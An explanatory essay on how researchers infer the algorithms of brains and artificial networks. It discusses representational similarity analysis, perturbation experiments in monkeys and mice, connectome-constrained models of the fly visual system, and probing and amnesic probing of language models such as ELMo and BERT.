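Other researchers have tested analyses on networks whose workings they at least partly knew. Neuroscientists often rank artificial networks as models of the brain by how well a linear regression on each network's activity predicts neural recordings. Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023), in *System Identification of Neural Systems*, replaced the recordings with activity from a known artificial network and tested whether the ranking would identify its architecture from six candidates. The ranking usually did, but it failed for several layers in three of the networks. Some layers of ResNet18, which has no feedback connections, were best matched by CORnet-S, which has them. With a real brain, this mistake would have led researchers to infer feedback that did not exist. The test was also easier than a real one, because the data had no noise and the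 right answer was always among the candidates.

Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski (2026), in *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity*, used a simulated zebrafish that swims and turns in response to moving stripes, and whose entire circuit they knew. They had a language model repeatedly write and improve programs to predict the activity of 36 neural units. The best program predicted that activity more accurately than standard forecasting methods, but it had the wrong connections between the units and failed on a motion pattern the researchers had held back. Unrecorded neurons, a problem for models of real circuits, can't explain these failures, because all 36 units were recorded. When the researchers supplied a wiring diagram showing which connections existed, the search found models with roughly the right connection strengths and signs, and these models also worked on the new pattern.

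A wrong model can even have a lower prediction error than the right one. Lueckmann and colleagues used the circuit's true equations to forecast its activity but left out the visual input. The predicted activity died away, and the forecasts were worse than those from predicting the average of recent activity. A researcher judging by prediction error, without data on the input, would have rejected the correct mechanism.

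### Easy and hard features

Researchers in these tests had trouble finding how a system worked, and a system's activity can also give a distorted picture of what it computes. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained a small network on inputs of 32 binary digits. The network had to report an easy feature, the value of one digit, and a hard one, whether the sum of four other digits was odd. The remaining 27 digits were irrelevant.

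The network learned both features perfectly, including on inputs it had never seen. The researchers then examined its last hidden layer, the final set of units before the output. At this point the two features have equivalent jobs, since the network reads each answer from the layer with a weighted sum. To measure how much of the layer's activity was due to a feature f, they fitted a linear regression that predicts the activity from the feature, and calculated

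R² = 1 − E‖h − ĥ(f)‖² / E‖h‖²,

where h is the activity with its average subtracted, ĥ(f) is the prediction, and E is an average over inputs. The easy feature explained over 50% of the variance, and the hard one about 5%.

A layer of two units shows how this can happen without a difference in accuracy. Suppose one unit is 3 when the easy feature is present and −3 when it is absent, while the other is 1 when the hard feature is present and −1 when it is absent. If the features are independent and each is present half the time, the units have variances of 9 and 1, so the easy feature explains 90% of the total variance and the hard one 10%. But the sign of each unit gives its feature without error, and the next layer can compensate for the smaller signal with a larger weight.

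The real network also used the weaker signal to produce its answers. Lampinen and colleagues estimated the difference in activity between when a feature is present and when it is absent, then added or subtracted a multiple of it. They could reverse the network's answer about either feature on every test input without affecting its answers about the other. Reversing the answer about the hard feature took a smaller change, as expected from that feature's smaller share of the variance.

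Variance is therefore a poor guide to importance, but many analyses rely on it. Principal component analysis, for example, summarises activity by the directions in which it varies most. When the researchers kept only the top two components, the network still output the easy feature perfectly but performed at chance on the hard one, which needed at least four components. Someone who saw only a two-dimensional plot of the activity would conclude that the network was doing something very simple.

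The order in which the network learned the two features partly explains why the easy one accounted for more of the variance. The network learned the easy feature almost immediately, and a linear decoder could recover it with at least 98% accuracy even before training. The easy feature's share of the variance then kept growing while the network learned the hard one. Training a network on the hard feature first narrowed the gap, but the easy feature still dominated.

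A network can represent a hard feature in several ways. The simplest such feature is XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two digits is 1. In the table, networks A and B both compute XOR using two hidden units. Network C has one hidden unit and only copies the first digit.

| Digits X, Y | XOR | A: "at least one", "not both" | B: "only X", "only Y" | C: X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 |
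| 0, 1 | 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 1 |

Network A outputs 1 if both of its hidden units are on, and network B outputs 1 if either of its hidden units is on. A's hidden units don't distinguish the input (0, 1) from (1, 0), and B's don't distinguish (0, 0) from (1, 1). Each network loses a distinction that the other keeps, so no decoder, however powerful, could reconstruct one network's hidden activity from the other's. The two networks compute the same function by different algorithms, using different intermediate quantities. By contrast, the natural ways of representing a linear feature are all linear transformations of one another.

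A regression on the hard feature alone misses activity that represents steps towards it. Lampinen and colleagues therefore repeated the regression using all 16 combinations of the four relevant digits, which accounts for any function of those digits. With this regression, the gap remained large when the network had learned both features together and vanished only when it had learned the hard feature first, so the missed activity and the order of learning both contribute to the gap. The method requires already knowing which inputs matter, and Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge in their 2025 paper that this is rarely practical for a brain.

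The researchers found similar biases in transformers, the type of network behind most language models, and in networks that classify images. Features that were more common in the training data or came earlier in a transformer's output also tended to account for more of the variance. But some image networks represented shape more strongly than colour despite learning colour first, and certain training settings produced a slight bias towards the hard feature.

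### Comparing systems by what they treat as alike

Such biases also affect *representational similarity analysis*, which tests whether inputs that produce similar activity in one system also do so in another. Researchers measure the distance between the activity patterns for every pair of inputs in each system, then correlate the two sets of distances. The method is popular for comparing brains with artificial networks because it does not require matching their individual units.

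The three networks in the table show how it can mislead. Four inputs make six pairs: 00–01, 00–10, 00–11, 01–10, 01–11 and 10–11. In that order, the squared distances between hidden states are

A: 1, 1, 2, 0, 1, 1
B: 1, 1, 0, 2, 1, 1
C: 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0.

The correlation between A and B is −1, the lowest possible, and the correlation of C with either is 0. By this measure, A and B, which both compute XOR, are each closer to C, which just copies a digit, than to each other. The low score for A and B reflects a real difference in their algorithms, but the ranking is the reverse of how similar the networks are in what they compute.

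Lampinen and colleagues found this kind of reversal in trained networks. A network that computed both an easy and a hard feature looked very similar to networks that computed only the easy one, and very different from networks that computed only the hard one. Networks that had learned the same hard features could look less like each other than like networks that had learned easy features from the same inputs.

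The analysis is partly right in these cases. As the 2025 paper points out, the network with both features looks like the easy-only networks because they share a computation. The mistake is to assume that whatever they don't share is unimportant.

This creates a problem for a common way of estimating the highest score that noise allows a model of the brain to reach, which is to use one person's brain activity to predict another's. Two people might carry out the same hard computation in incompatible formats, which would lower the estimate. A model could then reach the estimated maximum by matching only the easy features. In one example from the experiments, networks that computed several easy features matched the hard-feature networks better than the hard-feature networks matched each other.

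### Changing the similarities without changing the function

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, studied this separation between function and representation mathematically. They began with linear networks that have one hidden layer. The input x produces the hidden activity h = W₁x, and the output is W₂h, where W₁ and W₂ are matrices of weights. For any invertible matrix G,

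W₂W₁ = (W₂G⁻¹)(GW₁),

because G⁻¹G cancels out. So one can replace W₁ with GW₁ and W₂ with W₂G⁻¹, and the network will give the same output for every possible input. The hidden activity, however, changes from h to Gh. If we measure the similarity of two inputs by the dot product of their hidden activity, it changes from hᵢᵀhⱼ to hᵢᵀGᵀGhⱼ. This leaves all similarities the same if G only rotates or reflects the activity, but in general it does not.

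Suppose three inputs, p, q and r, produce the hidden activity (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Then r is at a distance of 1 from both p and q. If G triples the second unit's activity, and that unit's outgoing weights are divided by three to compensate, the hidden activity becomes (1, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 3). Now r is three times as far from p as from q, but the outputs do not change.

A network can also carry irrelevant information in its hidden layer if the output weights cancel it. Braun and colleagues used this to make the hidden activity of a linear network form the shape of an elephant while the network still performed its task. They then adjusted a nonlinear network that classified handwritten digits until its hidden activity across 1,024 images looked like a picture of two elephants. Its predicted labels for the training images did not change.

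The same freedom can mislead researchers who use decoders. When Braun and colleagues let a linear network's weights drift among equally good solutions, a linear decoder fitted at the start soon failed, although the network's outputs stayed the same. Neuroscientists have observed similar drift in brain activity, but it need not mean that the brain has started computing something different.

The proof does not establish a change of algorithm. Tripling a unit's activity and dividing its outgoing weights by three is like switching a measurement from yards to feet and adjusting the next calculation to match. A more general G mixes several units together, but because it is invertible, a linear decoder fitted to the new activity can recover all the old quantities. Networks A and B, by contrast, discard different information. A linear network also has very little algorithm to change, since its two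 steps are equivalent to multiplying by the single matrix W₂W₁. Representational similarity analysis can therefore show a large difference between two networks whose procedures are the same apart from a choice of coordinates.

High similarity is also inconclusive, because changing only W₂ makes the network compute a different function without changing its hidden activity.

### Computing with encrypted numbers

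Lampinen and colleagues use homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data without decrypting it, as an extreme case of the separation between format and computation. A small version of RSA, a well-known encryption method, illustrates the idea. It encrypts a number by raising it to the power of 3 and taking the remainder after dividing by 33. It decrypts the result by raising it to the power of 7 and again taking the remainder after dividing by 33.

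Encrypting 2 gives 8. Encrypting 4 gives 31, the remainder when 4³ = 64 is divided by 33. Someone who has only the encrypted numbers can multiply them to get 248, which leaves a remainder of 17 when divided by 33. Decrypting 17 gives 8, which is 2 × 4. This works because 2³ × 4³ = (2 × 4)³, and it gives the right product as long as that product is less than 33.

Encryption scrambles the relationships between the numbers. For instance, 2, 3, 4 and 5 become 8, 27, 31 and 26, so the encrypted values of 3 and 5 are adjacent while those of 2 and 3 are far apart. A linear decoder or a comparison of similarities would reveal little order. With so few numbers, one could break the code by listing them all, but practical systems use numbers far too large for that.

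Simple RSA encryption supports only multiplication, but other schemes allow any calculation built from additions and multiplications. Each encrypted intermediate result decrypts to the corresponding result of the ordinary calculation. A system using such a scheme could therefore follow an algorithm step by step while a linear decoder found none of the intermediate quantities. In the table machine that added numbers, by contrast, a linear decoder could recover a carry that the machine never computed. Linear decodability is thus neither necessary nor sufficient for a quantity to be part of the algorithm.

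### Why do representations look alike?

Artificial networks and brains often show similar patterns of activity, which is puzzling if a system can use almost any format. The reason may be that most possible formats are impractical. Homomorphic encryption, for example, is too slow for many uses, and Lampinen and colleagues suggest that similar pressures push brains and trained networks towards simpler formats. Only some formats may be efficient to compute, and learning may tend to find only some of those.

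Braun and colleagues identify one such pressure in linear networks, which is noise in the weights. Consider a network with one hidden unit that must output 1 when its input is 1. Any two weights with w₁w₂ = 1 will do. If each weight varies randomly with a small variance σ², the expected squared error is approximately

σ²(w₁² + w₂²).

This is 2σ² if both weights are 1, but about 100σ² if they are 10 and 0.1. In larger linear networks, the solutions that best withstand noise in the weights all have the same similarity structure, which depends only on the training data. Neither noise in the inputs nor a need to perform well on new data has this effect. The result gives a reason for systems to converge, but only if they face enough noise in their weights or some other pressure with the same effect. Braun and colleagues don't present it as a general law. They found a similar sensitivity to noise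 in nonlinear networks, but only by comparing trained networks with versions they had deliberately altered.

Lampinen and colleagues also suggest, less encouragingly, that systems may look alike because the easiest features dominate activity in all of them, whether or not those features matter most to what each system computes. This could explain why very different networks predict brain activity about equally well. When Han and colleagues compared many networks with macaque recordings, the scores had standard deviations below 0.025 in three of the four visual areas they examined.

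Both explanations could be partly true, but they lead to different predictions about hard features. If common constraints determine the whole format, systems that compute the same hard feature should represent it in similar ways. If easy features are responsible, removing them from the comparison should eliminate most of the similarity. Lampinen and colleagues' small networks did not have especially similar representations when trained on the same hard feature, which favours the second explanation for those networks. Nobody can yet run the same test on a brain with much confidence, because it requires knowing which hard features the brain computes.

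Researchers could also compare how activity changes over time. Lindsay describes a study of recurrent networks by Maheswaranathan and colleagues, in which the similarities between activity patterns depended partly on details unrelated to the networks' function, while certain features of the dynamics were more consistent. This suggests that networks can converge on a way of transforming their activity even when they look different under representational similarity analysis.

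## Perturbing brains and mapping their wiring

Researchers also change neural activity to see whether a decision changes, because recordings alone cannot show that the decision depends on the activity that accompanies it.

In the best-studied case, monkeys judge which way a pattern is moving. Two areas of their cortex seemed to have clear roles. Neurons in the middle temporal area (MT), which corresponds to V5/MT+ in humans, respond to motion in particular directions. Neurons in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP) gradually raise or lower their firing as the monkey watches, and do so faster when the motion is stronger. Neurons that keep a running total of the evidence would behave this way, and an influential model held that LIP either computes this total or reflects it.

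*Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream* (Katz, Yates and colleagues, 2016) tested both areas in two monkeys. The monkeys watched a group of small striped patches for about a second. Some patches drifted together in one of two opposite directions while the rest flickered, and the monkeys reported the overall direction by looking at one of two targets.

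The researchers first recorded from 157 neurons in MT and 200 in LIP. On some trials they repeated an earlier display exactly, and the monkeys did not always give the same answer. A neuron's *choice probability* is the chance that it fired more on one of these trials when the monkey made the choice the neuron favours than on another when the monkey made the opposite choice. A neuron unrelated to the choice scores 0.5. The average was 0.54 in MT and 0.70 in LIP, so decoding the monkey's choice would work much better with a typical LIP neuron than with a typical MT neuron.

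They then injected muscimol, a drug that silences neurons, into one area at a time. Electrodes next to the injection confirmed that the neurons had stopped firing, over an estimated radius of about 2.5 mm. To measure the effect on behaviour, the researchers fitted the curve

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(x − α))),

where P is the probability of choosing one particular target and x is the strength of motion towards it, with negative values for motion the other way. The slope β measures the monkey's sensitivity to motion, and α measures its bias.

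Silencing MT reduced β by 68.5% on average over six sessions. Silencing LIP reduced it by 3.7% over 21 sessions, which is within chance, and produced no detectable bias. With these reductions, an unbiased monkey that normally answered 90% correctly at a given motion strength would answer about 67% correctly with MT silenced and 89% with LIP silenced.

Two checks support these results. When the researchers moved the pattern to a part of the visual field that the silenced MT neurons didn't cover, performance recovered, so the drug had not simply made the monkeys drowsy. The drug also worked in LIP, even though the monkeys could still judge motion after those injections. In a different task, where they could freely choose either of two targets, they chose the one on the side opposite the injection about 9% less often.

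The monkeys thus seemed able to do without LIP, the area from which one can best decode their choice. Katz and colleagues suggest that the LIP signals might be feedback from wherever the brain makes the decision, or a by-product of long training. If so, LIP activity would be like the lamp on the table machine, which lit up for every carry without affecting the sum.

### An effect that wore off

Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022), in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated at two time scales*, suspected instead that other neurons had compensated for the loss of LIP activity. They mapped the LIP neurons that stay active while a monkey plans an eye movement, and found them spread over an area 6–10 mm long and 3–7 mm wide. They then silenced about 1.5 times as much tissue as the earlier experiment had, in one hemisphere of each of four monkeys.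 Three monkeys received muscimol, and the fourth had an engineered receptor that let the researchers silence its neurons with another drug. Two monkeys judged the direction of moving dots, and the other two judged which of two targets had appeared first.

In the first 100 trials after the first inactivation, all four monkeys became biased against the target on the side opposite the silenced hemisphere. In sessions that began with a clear bias, they chose correctly about 60% of the time when that target was correct and 80–100% of the time when the other one was. The bias then faded and was almost gone by 500 trials. In the three monkeys that received muscimol, it was also weaker in later sessions.

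The electrodes still detected no return of activity in the silenced neurons, so the neurons had not recovered. Two of the monkeys also still favoured treats on the unaffected side when given a choice at the end of the experiment. The compensation therefore seems to have been specific to the task they had practised.

Averaging over a long session, or over many sessions, could easily hide an effect like this. That may not fully explain the earlier result, since Katz and colleagues looked for signs of compensation within and across sessions and found none. Jeurissen and colleagues suspect that the smaller injections left enough of LIP working for the remaining neurons to compensate more quickly. They also suggest that the conspicuous striped patches may have discouraged the monkeys from adding up evidence over time. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiments differed in too many ways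 to show which, if either, is right.

It is also unclear which neurons took over. The review *Combining brain perturbation and neuroimaging in non-human primates* describes an fMRI experiment in which Wilke and colleagues silenced LIP in one hemisphere. When monkeys chose a target on the affected side despite their bias against it, several other areas in both hemispheres became more active. The extra activity is consistent with compensation, but it might not have caused the choice.

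Compensation can hide a part's role in an algorithm. Suppose the column machine has a spare carry cell that takes over after the main one causes a few errors. If someone jams the main cell, the machine will soon add correctly again, even though that cell had handled every carry until then. Jeurissen and colleagues write that "causation does not imply necessity". Silencing a region can also make it seem responsible for a function that other areas perform, because suddenly losing its input can disrupt those areas. They cite earlier work in which inactivating a region disrupted behaviour without establishing that the region normally performed the function.

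Even a permanent bias would not have shown what LIP computes. In the fitted curve, changing α has the same effect as adding a constant to the evidence for one side. A monkey might show this bias because its running total starts closer to one answer, because it demands more evidence for the other, or because it has come to value one target less. These are different algorithms, and choices alone can't distinguish them.

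Response times and simultaneous recordings can help researchers interpret a perturbation. *A neural mechanism for terminating decisions* (2023) studied the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps to control eye movements. The researchers silenced part of it on one side and fitted a model in which monkeys accumulate evidence until it reaches a threshold. The threshold for choices towards the affected side rose by 31.9%, and activity in LIP built up for longer before the monkeys responded. This suggests that the colliculus helps to stop the accumulation, which is a separate step from the accumulation itself. The finding describes part of an algorithm, but it depends on the model, because the fitted threshold is meaningful only if monkeys do accumulate evidence in this way.

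### Activating chosen neurons with light

Muscimol silences all the neurons it reaches, whatever they encode. Newer methods can target neurons according to what they respond to. Researchers genetically modify neurons to produce one protein that makes them fire in response to light and another that glows when they are active. They then split an infrared laser into many small spots, aim these at chosen neurons, and film the rest of the population through the same microscope.

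Shin, Ogando and colleagues (2025), in *Recurrent pattern completion drives the neocortical representation of sensory inference*, used this method to study an optical illusion in which an arrangement of shapes makes an observer see a bar that isn't there. They found neurons in the primary visual cortex of mice that respond to the illusory bar but not to the same shapes rearranged so that the bar disappears. They then activated about 18 of these neurons at a time without showing the mouse any image.

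To see whether the activity spread, the researchers trained a linear decoder on responses to four images, two with an illusory bar and two without. They used only neurons more than 50 micrometres from any target, to exclude cells the laser might have activated directly. The decoder matched the laser-driven activity to the expected image 40% of the time, compared with 48% for activity from real images and 25% by chance. When they instead activated a similar number of neurons that respond to the individual shapes, the decoder did no better than chance.

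This is evidence about a transformation, because it shows how activity in one group of neurons produces a pattern in others. Recordings of natural responses could not have shown this as clearly, since neurons may respond together because they share an input. But the decoder had to assign one of four labels to any activity it received, so a correct label means only that the activity was more like the response to the expected image than to the other three. The activity could still have been quite unlike any natural response. On average, the stimulation also suppressed the surrounding neurons for a long time. Shin and colleagues did not test whether the mice saw a bar.

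*Probing inter-areal computations with a two-photon holographic mesoscope*, by Abdeladim, Jagadisan and colleagues (2026), extends the method to several areas of the cortex at once. The researchers activated patterns of 3 to 20 neurons in one visual area and fitted a decoder to activity outside that area. The decoder identified the activated pattern correctly 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The researchers could therefore trace specific effects from one area to others, but they recorded only 4.5 images a second, which is far too slow to show the order in which neurons fired.

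The targeting is also imperfect. In one test, 70% of the targeted neurons responded. The region in which light could activate a neuron was 23–38 micrometres wide and 35–77 micrometres deep, depending on the conditions. A cell body is only about 15 micrometres across, so light aimed at one neuron can also activate its neighbours. In *Fast photostimulus optimization for holographic control of neural ensemble activity in vivo*, Triplett, Bäumler and colleagues (2025) reduce this problem by measuring how each neuron responds to light at nearby points and then calculating where to aim.

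Perfect aim would not guarantee natural activity. Suppose that two neurons, a and b, always fire equally in ordinary life, and that a third neuron's activity is

c = max(0, a − b).

In normal conditions the third neuron, c, is always silent, so it contributes nothing to behaviour. If a researcher activates neuron a alone, c will fire and may cause a movement. The connection is real, but the researcher would be wrong to conclude that the animal normally uses it. Silencing neuron b, for instance with muscimol, would also make c fire, so it could mislead the researcher in the same way.

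Researchers can reduce this risk by imposing only activity that the system itself produces in response to some other input, as interchange interventions do in artificial networks. In a brain, this would require reproducing the timing and amount of firing in every relevant neuron, which would include silencing some of them. Current experiments reproduce a small part of a pattern and rely on the brain to supply the rest.

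Even somewhat unnatural perturbations are useful as a demanding test of models. *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations* (2026) tested recurrent networks fitted to recordings. The generic networks that most researchers use poorly predicted what would happen when light altered the circuit's activity. Networks with more realistic features, such as separate excitatory and inhibitory neurons, did better.

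### What a wiring diagram adds

Stimulation can show that one group of neurons affects another without revealing the route. A *connectome*, a map of all the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them, narrows down the possible routes. Researchers published the first one almost 40 years ago, for a worm with about 300 neurons (Kyllmann and Keesey, 2026, *Connectomes*). Researchers have since mapped the entire central nervous system of both the larval and the adult fruit fly. Mammals are much harder to map because they have far more neurons. A mouse's brain has about 700 times as many as a fly's, and a human's about 850,000 times as many.

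Wiring alone can sometimes suggest what neurons do. Seung (2024), in *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, used the wiring of the fly's visual system to predict that certain cell types there detect the local orientation of a pattern. According to Kyllmann and Keesey, recordings have since confirmed the prediction for one group, the Dm3 cells.

But the number of synapses between two neurons does not determine how strongly one affects the other. A connectome also leaves out how excitable each neuron is, how quickly it responds, and how chemical signals alter the circuit from moment to moment. The microprocessor study had a complete wiring diagram and complete recordings, but its analyses still failed to explain the chip.

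Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, tried to fill in the missing quantities by assuming that they must allow the circuit to do its job. They built a model of the fly's motion pathways with 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. In simplified notation, the voltage Vᵢ of neuron i follows

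τᵢ dVᵢ/dt = −Vᵢ + rᵢ + eᵢ + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ max(0, Vⱼ),

where τᵢ determines how quickly the neuron responds, rᵢ is its resting voltage, and eᵢ is the input from light, which only the photoreceptors receive. The weight wᵢⱼ is the number of synapses from neuron j to neuron i, multiplied by the strength of a single synapse and by a sign that indicates whether the connection excites or inhibits.

The connectome provided the synapse counts, and data on neurotransmitters and receptors provided the signs of the connections. The researchers assumed that neurons of the same type share properties, which reduced the unknown quantities to 734. They then adjusted these until the model, together with a small decoding network, could estimate motion in video clips. They used no recordings of neural activity.

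The model still predicted much of what earlier experiments had found. The researchers compared it with 26 studies that had established whether each of 32 cell types responds more strongly to light getting brighter or darker. The median prediction of their ten best models was right for all 32. The models also correctly identified the fly's main motion detectors, the T4 and T5 cells, and predicted that the cells feeding into them are not selective for direction. Predicting direction selectivity well required both the detailed wiring and training on the task. Predictions were poor when the model had the wiring but random values for the unknown quantities, and when it was trained on the task with only a coarse map of which cell types connect to which.

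These constraints still allowed more than one mechanism. Lappalainen and colleagues trained 50 models with the same wiring on the same task, then examined T4c, a detector that responds to upward motion in real flies. The models fell into three groups, in which T4c preferred upward motion, preferred downward motion, or had no preference. Their average task errors were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357, respectively. The downward group's error was only about 0.4% higher than that of the group that matched the fly.

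The difference comes from the cells that inhibit T4c. In the correct models, a bright edge moving upwards excites T4c before it reaches the region that inhibits it, so T4c has time to respond. An edge moving downwards reaches the inhibitory region first, and the delayed inhibition cancels the excitation. For bright edges, the inhibition comes mainly from Mi4 cells, on the upper side. In the reversed models, Mi4 prefers darkness and Mi9, another inhibitory type, prefers light, which is the opposite of their real preferences. The delayed inhibition then comes from the other side, and T4c prefers downward motion. The correct and reversed models therefore have different intermediate quantities, although they share the same wiring diagram and do the task almost equally well.

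A single measurement can resolve this ambiguity. If researchers know from recordings that T4c prefers upward motion, they can discard the models in which it doesn't, and the remaining models also have the right preferences for Mi4 and Mi9.

Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, studied how much recording is needed to predict a network's activity when its connectivity is known. They used an artificial "teacher" network to stand in for the brain, and trained a "student" with the same connectivity but different neuron and synapse properties to reproduce its activity. They found that connectivity alone is often not enough to determine the activity of a network that performs a given task, but that adding recordings from a small subset of neurons can be enough to make the student match the teacher. They also developed a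 theory for identifying which neurons would be most informative to record.

The simplest case is a single neuron with a connection to itself. If its activity follows x(t + 1) = wx(t), it holds a value indefinitely when w = 1 and loses half of it at every step when w = 0.5. Both versions have the same wiring diagram. Recording two successive values is enough to determine w, as long as the first is not zero.

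Wiring data can in turn correct mistakes caused by recording too few neurons. In the earlier example of a pulse-counting circuit, a model fitted to the counter's activity wrongly implied that the counter sustained its own activity. A connectome would show 20 neurons feeding into the counter and no connection from the counter back to itself. This would not rule out a memory mechanism inside the cell, but it would give researchers good reason to examine those 20 neurons.

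Whether the fly results will carry over to mammals depends partly on how densely neurons connect. In simulations with networks that classify handwritten digits, Lappalainen and colleagues tried to predict each unit's activity from the wiring and the task. The typical correlation between predicted and true activity was 0.85 when networks had 10% of the possible connections, but 0.38 when they had 80%. Adding even noisy estimates of connection strength raised the correlation above 0.9 at every density.

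*Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap Between Artificial and Cortical Neural Activities* (2026) describes a dataset covering both the wiring and activity of nearly 12,000 neurons in the mouse visual cortex. In *Deep-learning-assisted simulation of a cortical circuit*, Ito, Haufler and colleagues (2026) used data on wiring, cell physiology and activity to build a model of the mouse primary visual cortex with about 67,000 neurons. They trained it only on brief responses to moving gratings, but it generalised to natural scenes. The strongest test of such a model will be whether it can predict the effects of perturbations before they are made. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* (2024) proposes using the fly's wiring to guide experiments that measure the causal effect of one neuron on another.

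### Access to brains and to artificial networks

Researchers who study artificial networks can already do most of what neuroscientists would like to do:

| Experiment | Brain | Artificial network |
|---|---|---|
| Record every unit | Usually a small fraction of them | Yes |
| Repeat a trial exactly | Same stimulus, but a different internal state | Yes |
| Transplant activity between trials | A rough imitation in small groups of neurons | Yes, in any set of units |
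| Know every connection | In a few small animals, without exact strengths | Yes, with exact strengths |
| Retrain from scratch | No | Yes, but expensive for large networks |

This assumes that researchers have the network's weights. Companies often keep these private for commercial reasons, though nothing in the system itself prevents access.

Most of the gaps in the first four rows are technical. Better microscopes and electrodes would record more neurons, better lasers would impose more accurate patterns, and new methods might measure the strength of each synapse in a living animal. Exact repetition would be more difficult. The monkeys in the motion experiment sometimes gave different answers to identical displays, partly because their brains were in a different state each time. A researcher would have to restore that whole state, which would include undoing any changes in the synapses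 since the previous trial. Even then, random molecular events could make the two trials diverge. In an artificial network, a researcher can restore the state and also fix the random numbers, so any difference between two runs comes from whatever the researcher changed.

Even perfect access to an adult brain would not reveal how it would have turned out had it developed differently. Neuroscientists can raise animals under different conditions, but they can't start the same animal again with one change. Researchers can retrain an artificial network with different starting weights or training data and see which features of the solution persist, much as Pagan and colleagues did when they compared their trained networks.

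Even with perfect access to a brain, researchers would still have to decide which parts of its activity to treat as the variables of an algorithm. They already face this problem with artificial networks, where, as Geiger and colleagues observe, only the computing power their tools require limits what they can record and alter. The column machine kept its carry in its own cell, but a trained network might spread a carry over hundreds of units, each of which also helps to encode other quantities. A layer of 1,000 units contains about 10³⁰¹ possible groups of units, not counting weighted combinations of them. An experimenter who alters the wrong group may see no effect on the carry and wrongly conclude that the network doesn't compute one.

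## Reading and removing information in artificial networks

Researchers can read a property from all the units in a layer of an artificial network, delete or rewrite it, and run the same input again. To train a probe, they run labelled inputs through the network, record the activity at one layer, and fit the probe to predict the labels from that activity, keeping the network's weights fixed. If the labels are parts of speech, a linear probe gives each part of speech a score and picks the one with the highest score. A nonlinear probe is a small network with hidden units between the activity and the scores.

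A probe's high accuracy on new sentences has two possible explanations. The network's activity may be organised by part of speech, or it may only identify each word, and the probe may have learned from the labels that "cat" is a noun and "of" a preposition.

To separate these possibilities, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that "cat" might always count as a verb. A network has no reason to organise its activity by such tags, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised them word by word. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's *selectivity* as its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones. They tested probes on the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018:

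| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The largest probe was barely more accurate than the linear one on real tags but much better at memorising, so its score is weaker evidence about ELMo. The control also complicates comparisons between layers. Linear probes were slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer (96.6%) than on its first, but more selective (31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes may have scored slightly higher on the first layer because word identity is easier to read from it.

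*Probing via Prompting* (2022) argues that accuracy on random tags depends on the layer as well as the probe. If a layer had a separate unit for every word, even a linear probe could learn any assignment of tags perfectly, because word identity would be easy to read from the layer. Selectivity is therefore more useful for comparing probes on one layer than for comparing layers.

### Information the network does not need

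A selective probe can still find information that doesn't help the network do its task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. From 392,702 training pairs they selected 69,652 in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so that tense could not help with the task. They trained other networks on a random sample of the same size, which mixed tenses, then probed both groups for tense using separate sentences. For one type of network, the probe identified tense with 82.8% accuracy after the network was trained only on the past tense and 82.9% after it was trained on the mixed-tense sample. Guessing would score 50%.

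Much of this information came from the word vectors the networks started with, which had already been trained on other text. When the same type of network started from random vectors, its scores fell to 63.1% and 63.8%, still above chance and almost equal. In a simpler experiment, the task was to determine whether two strings of a's and b's began with the same letter. The researchers inserted a "c" at random into half the strings, and a probe could detect the "c" well above chance, although it had no bearing on the answer. Networks with fewer units retained less of this information.

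### Deleting what the probe finds

If a network uses a property, deleting it should affect the network's behaviour. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, applied this test to BERT. They fitted a linear probe, removed the directions it used from the activity, fitted a new probe to what was left, and repeated this until no linear probe could beat a guess of the commonest label. For a single direction with unit vector w, the removal step is

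h′ = h − (w · h)w,

which leaves h′ with no component along w. They then measured how often BERT's final step still predicted the right word. Removing many directions could do damage whatever they encode, so they also removed the same number of random ones. In the main experiment BERT could see the word it had to predict, and its accuracy before any removal was about 94%.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After removing random directions |
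|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (45 tags) | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech (12 tags) | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places etc. | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

The probes could read phrase boundaries well, but deleting this information did not lower BERT's accuracy. When the experimenters hid the word BERT had to predict, as in its original training, the deletions lowered accuracy by only 0.8 and 1.5 percentage points. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use this information in earlier layers. They found no correlation between probe accuracy and the effect of removal, although they compared only six properties.

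Deletion may also remove properties that correlate with the target. To check for this, the researchers restored the correct labels and retrained BERT's final step. Accuracy mostly recovered for parts of speech, which suggests that the labels themselves had mattered. It did not fully recover for grammatical relations between words. For those, the procedure had removed 738 directions, and even removing random directions left accuracy at only 12.3%.

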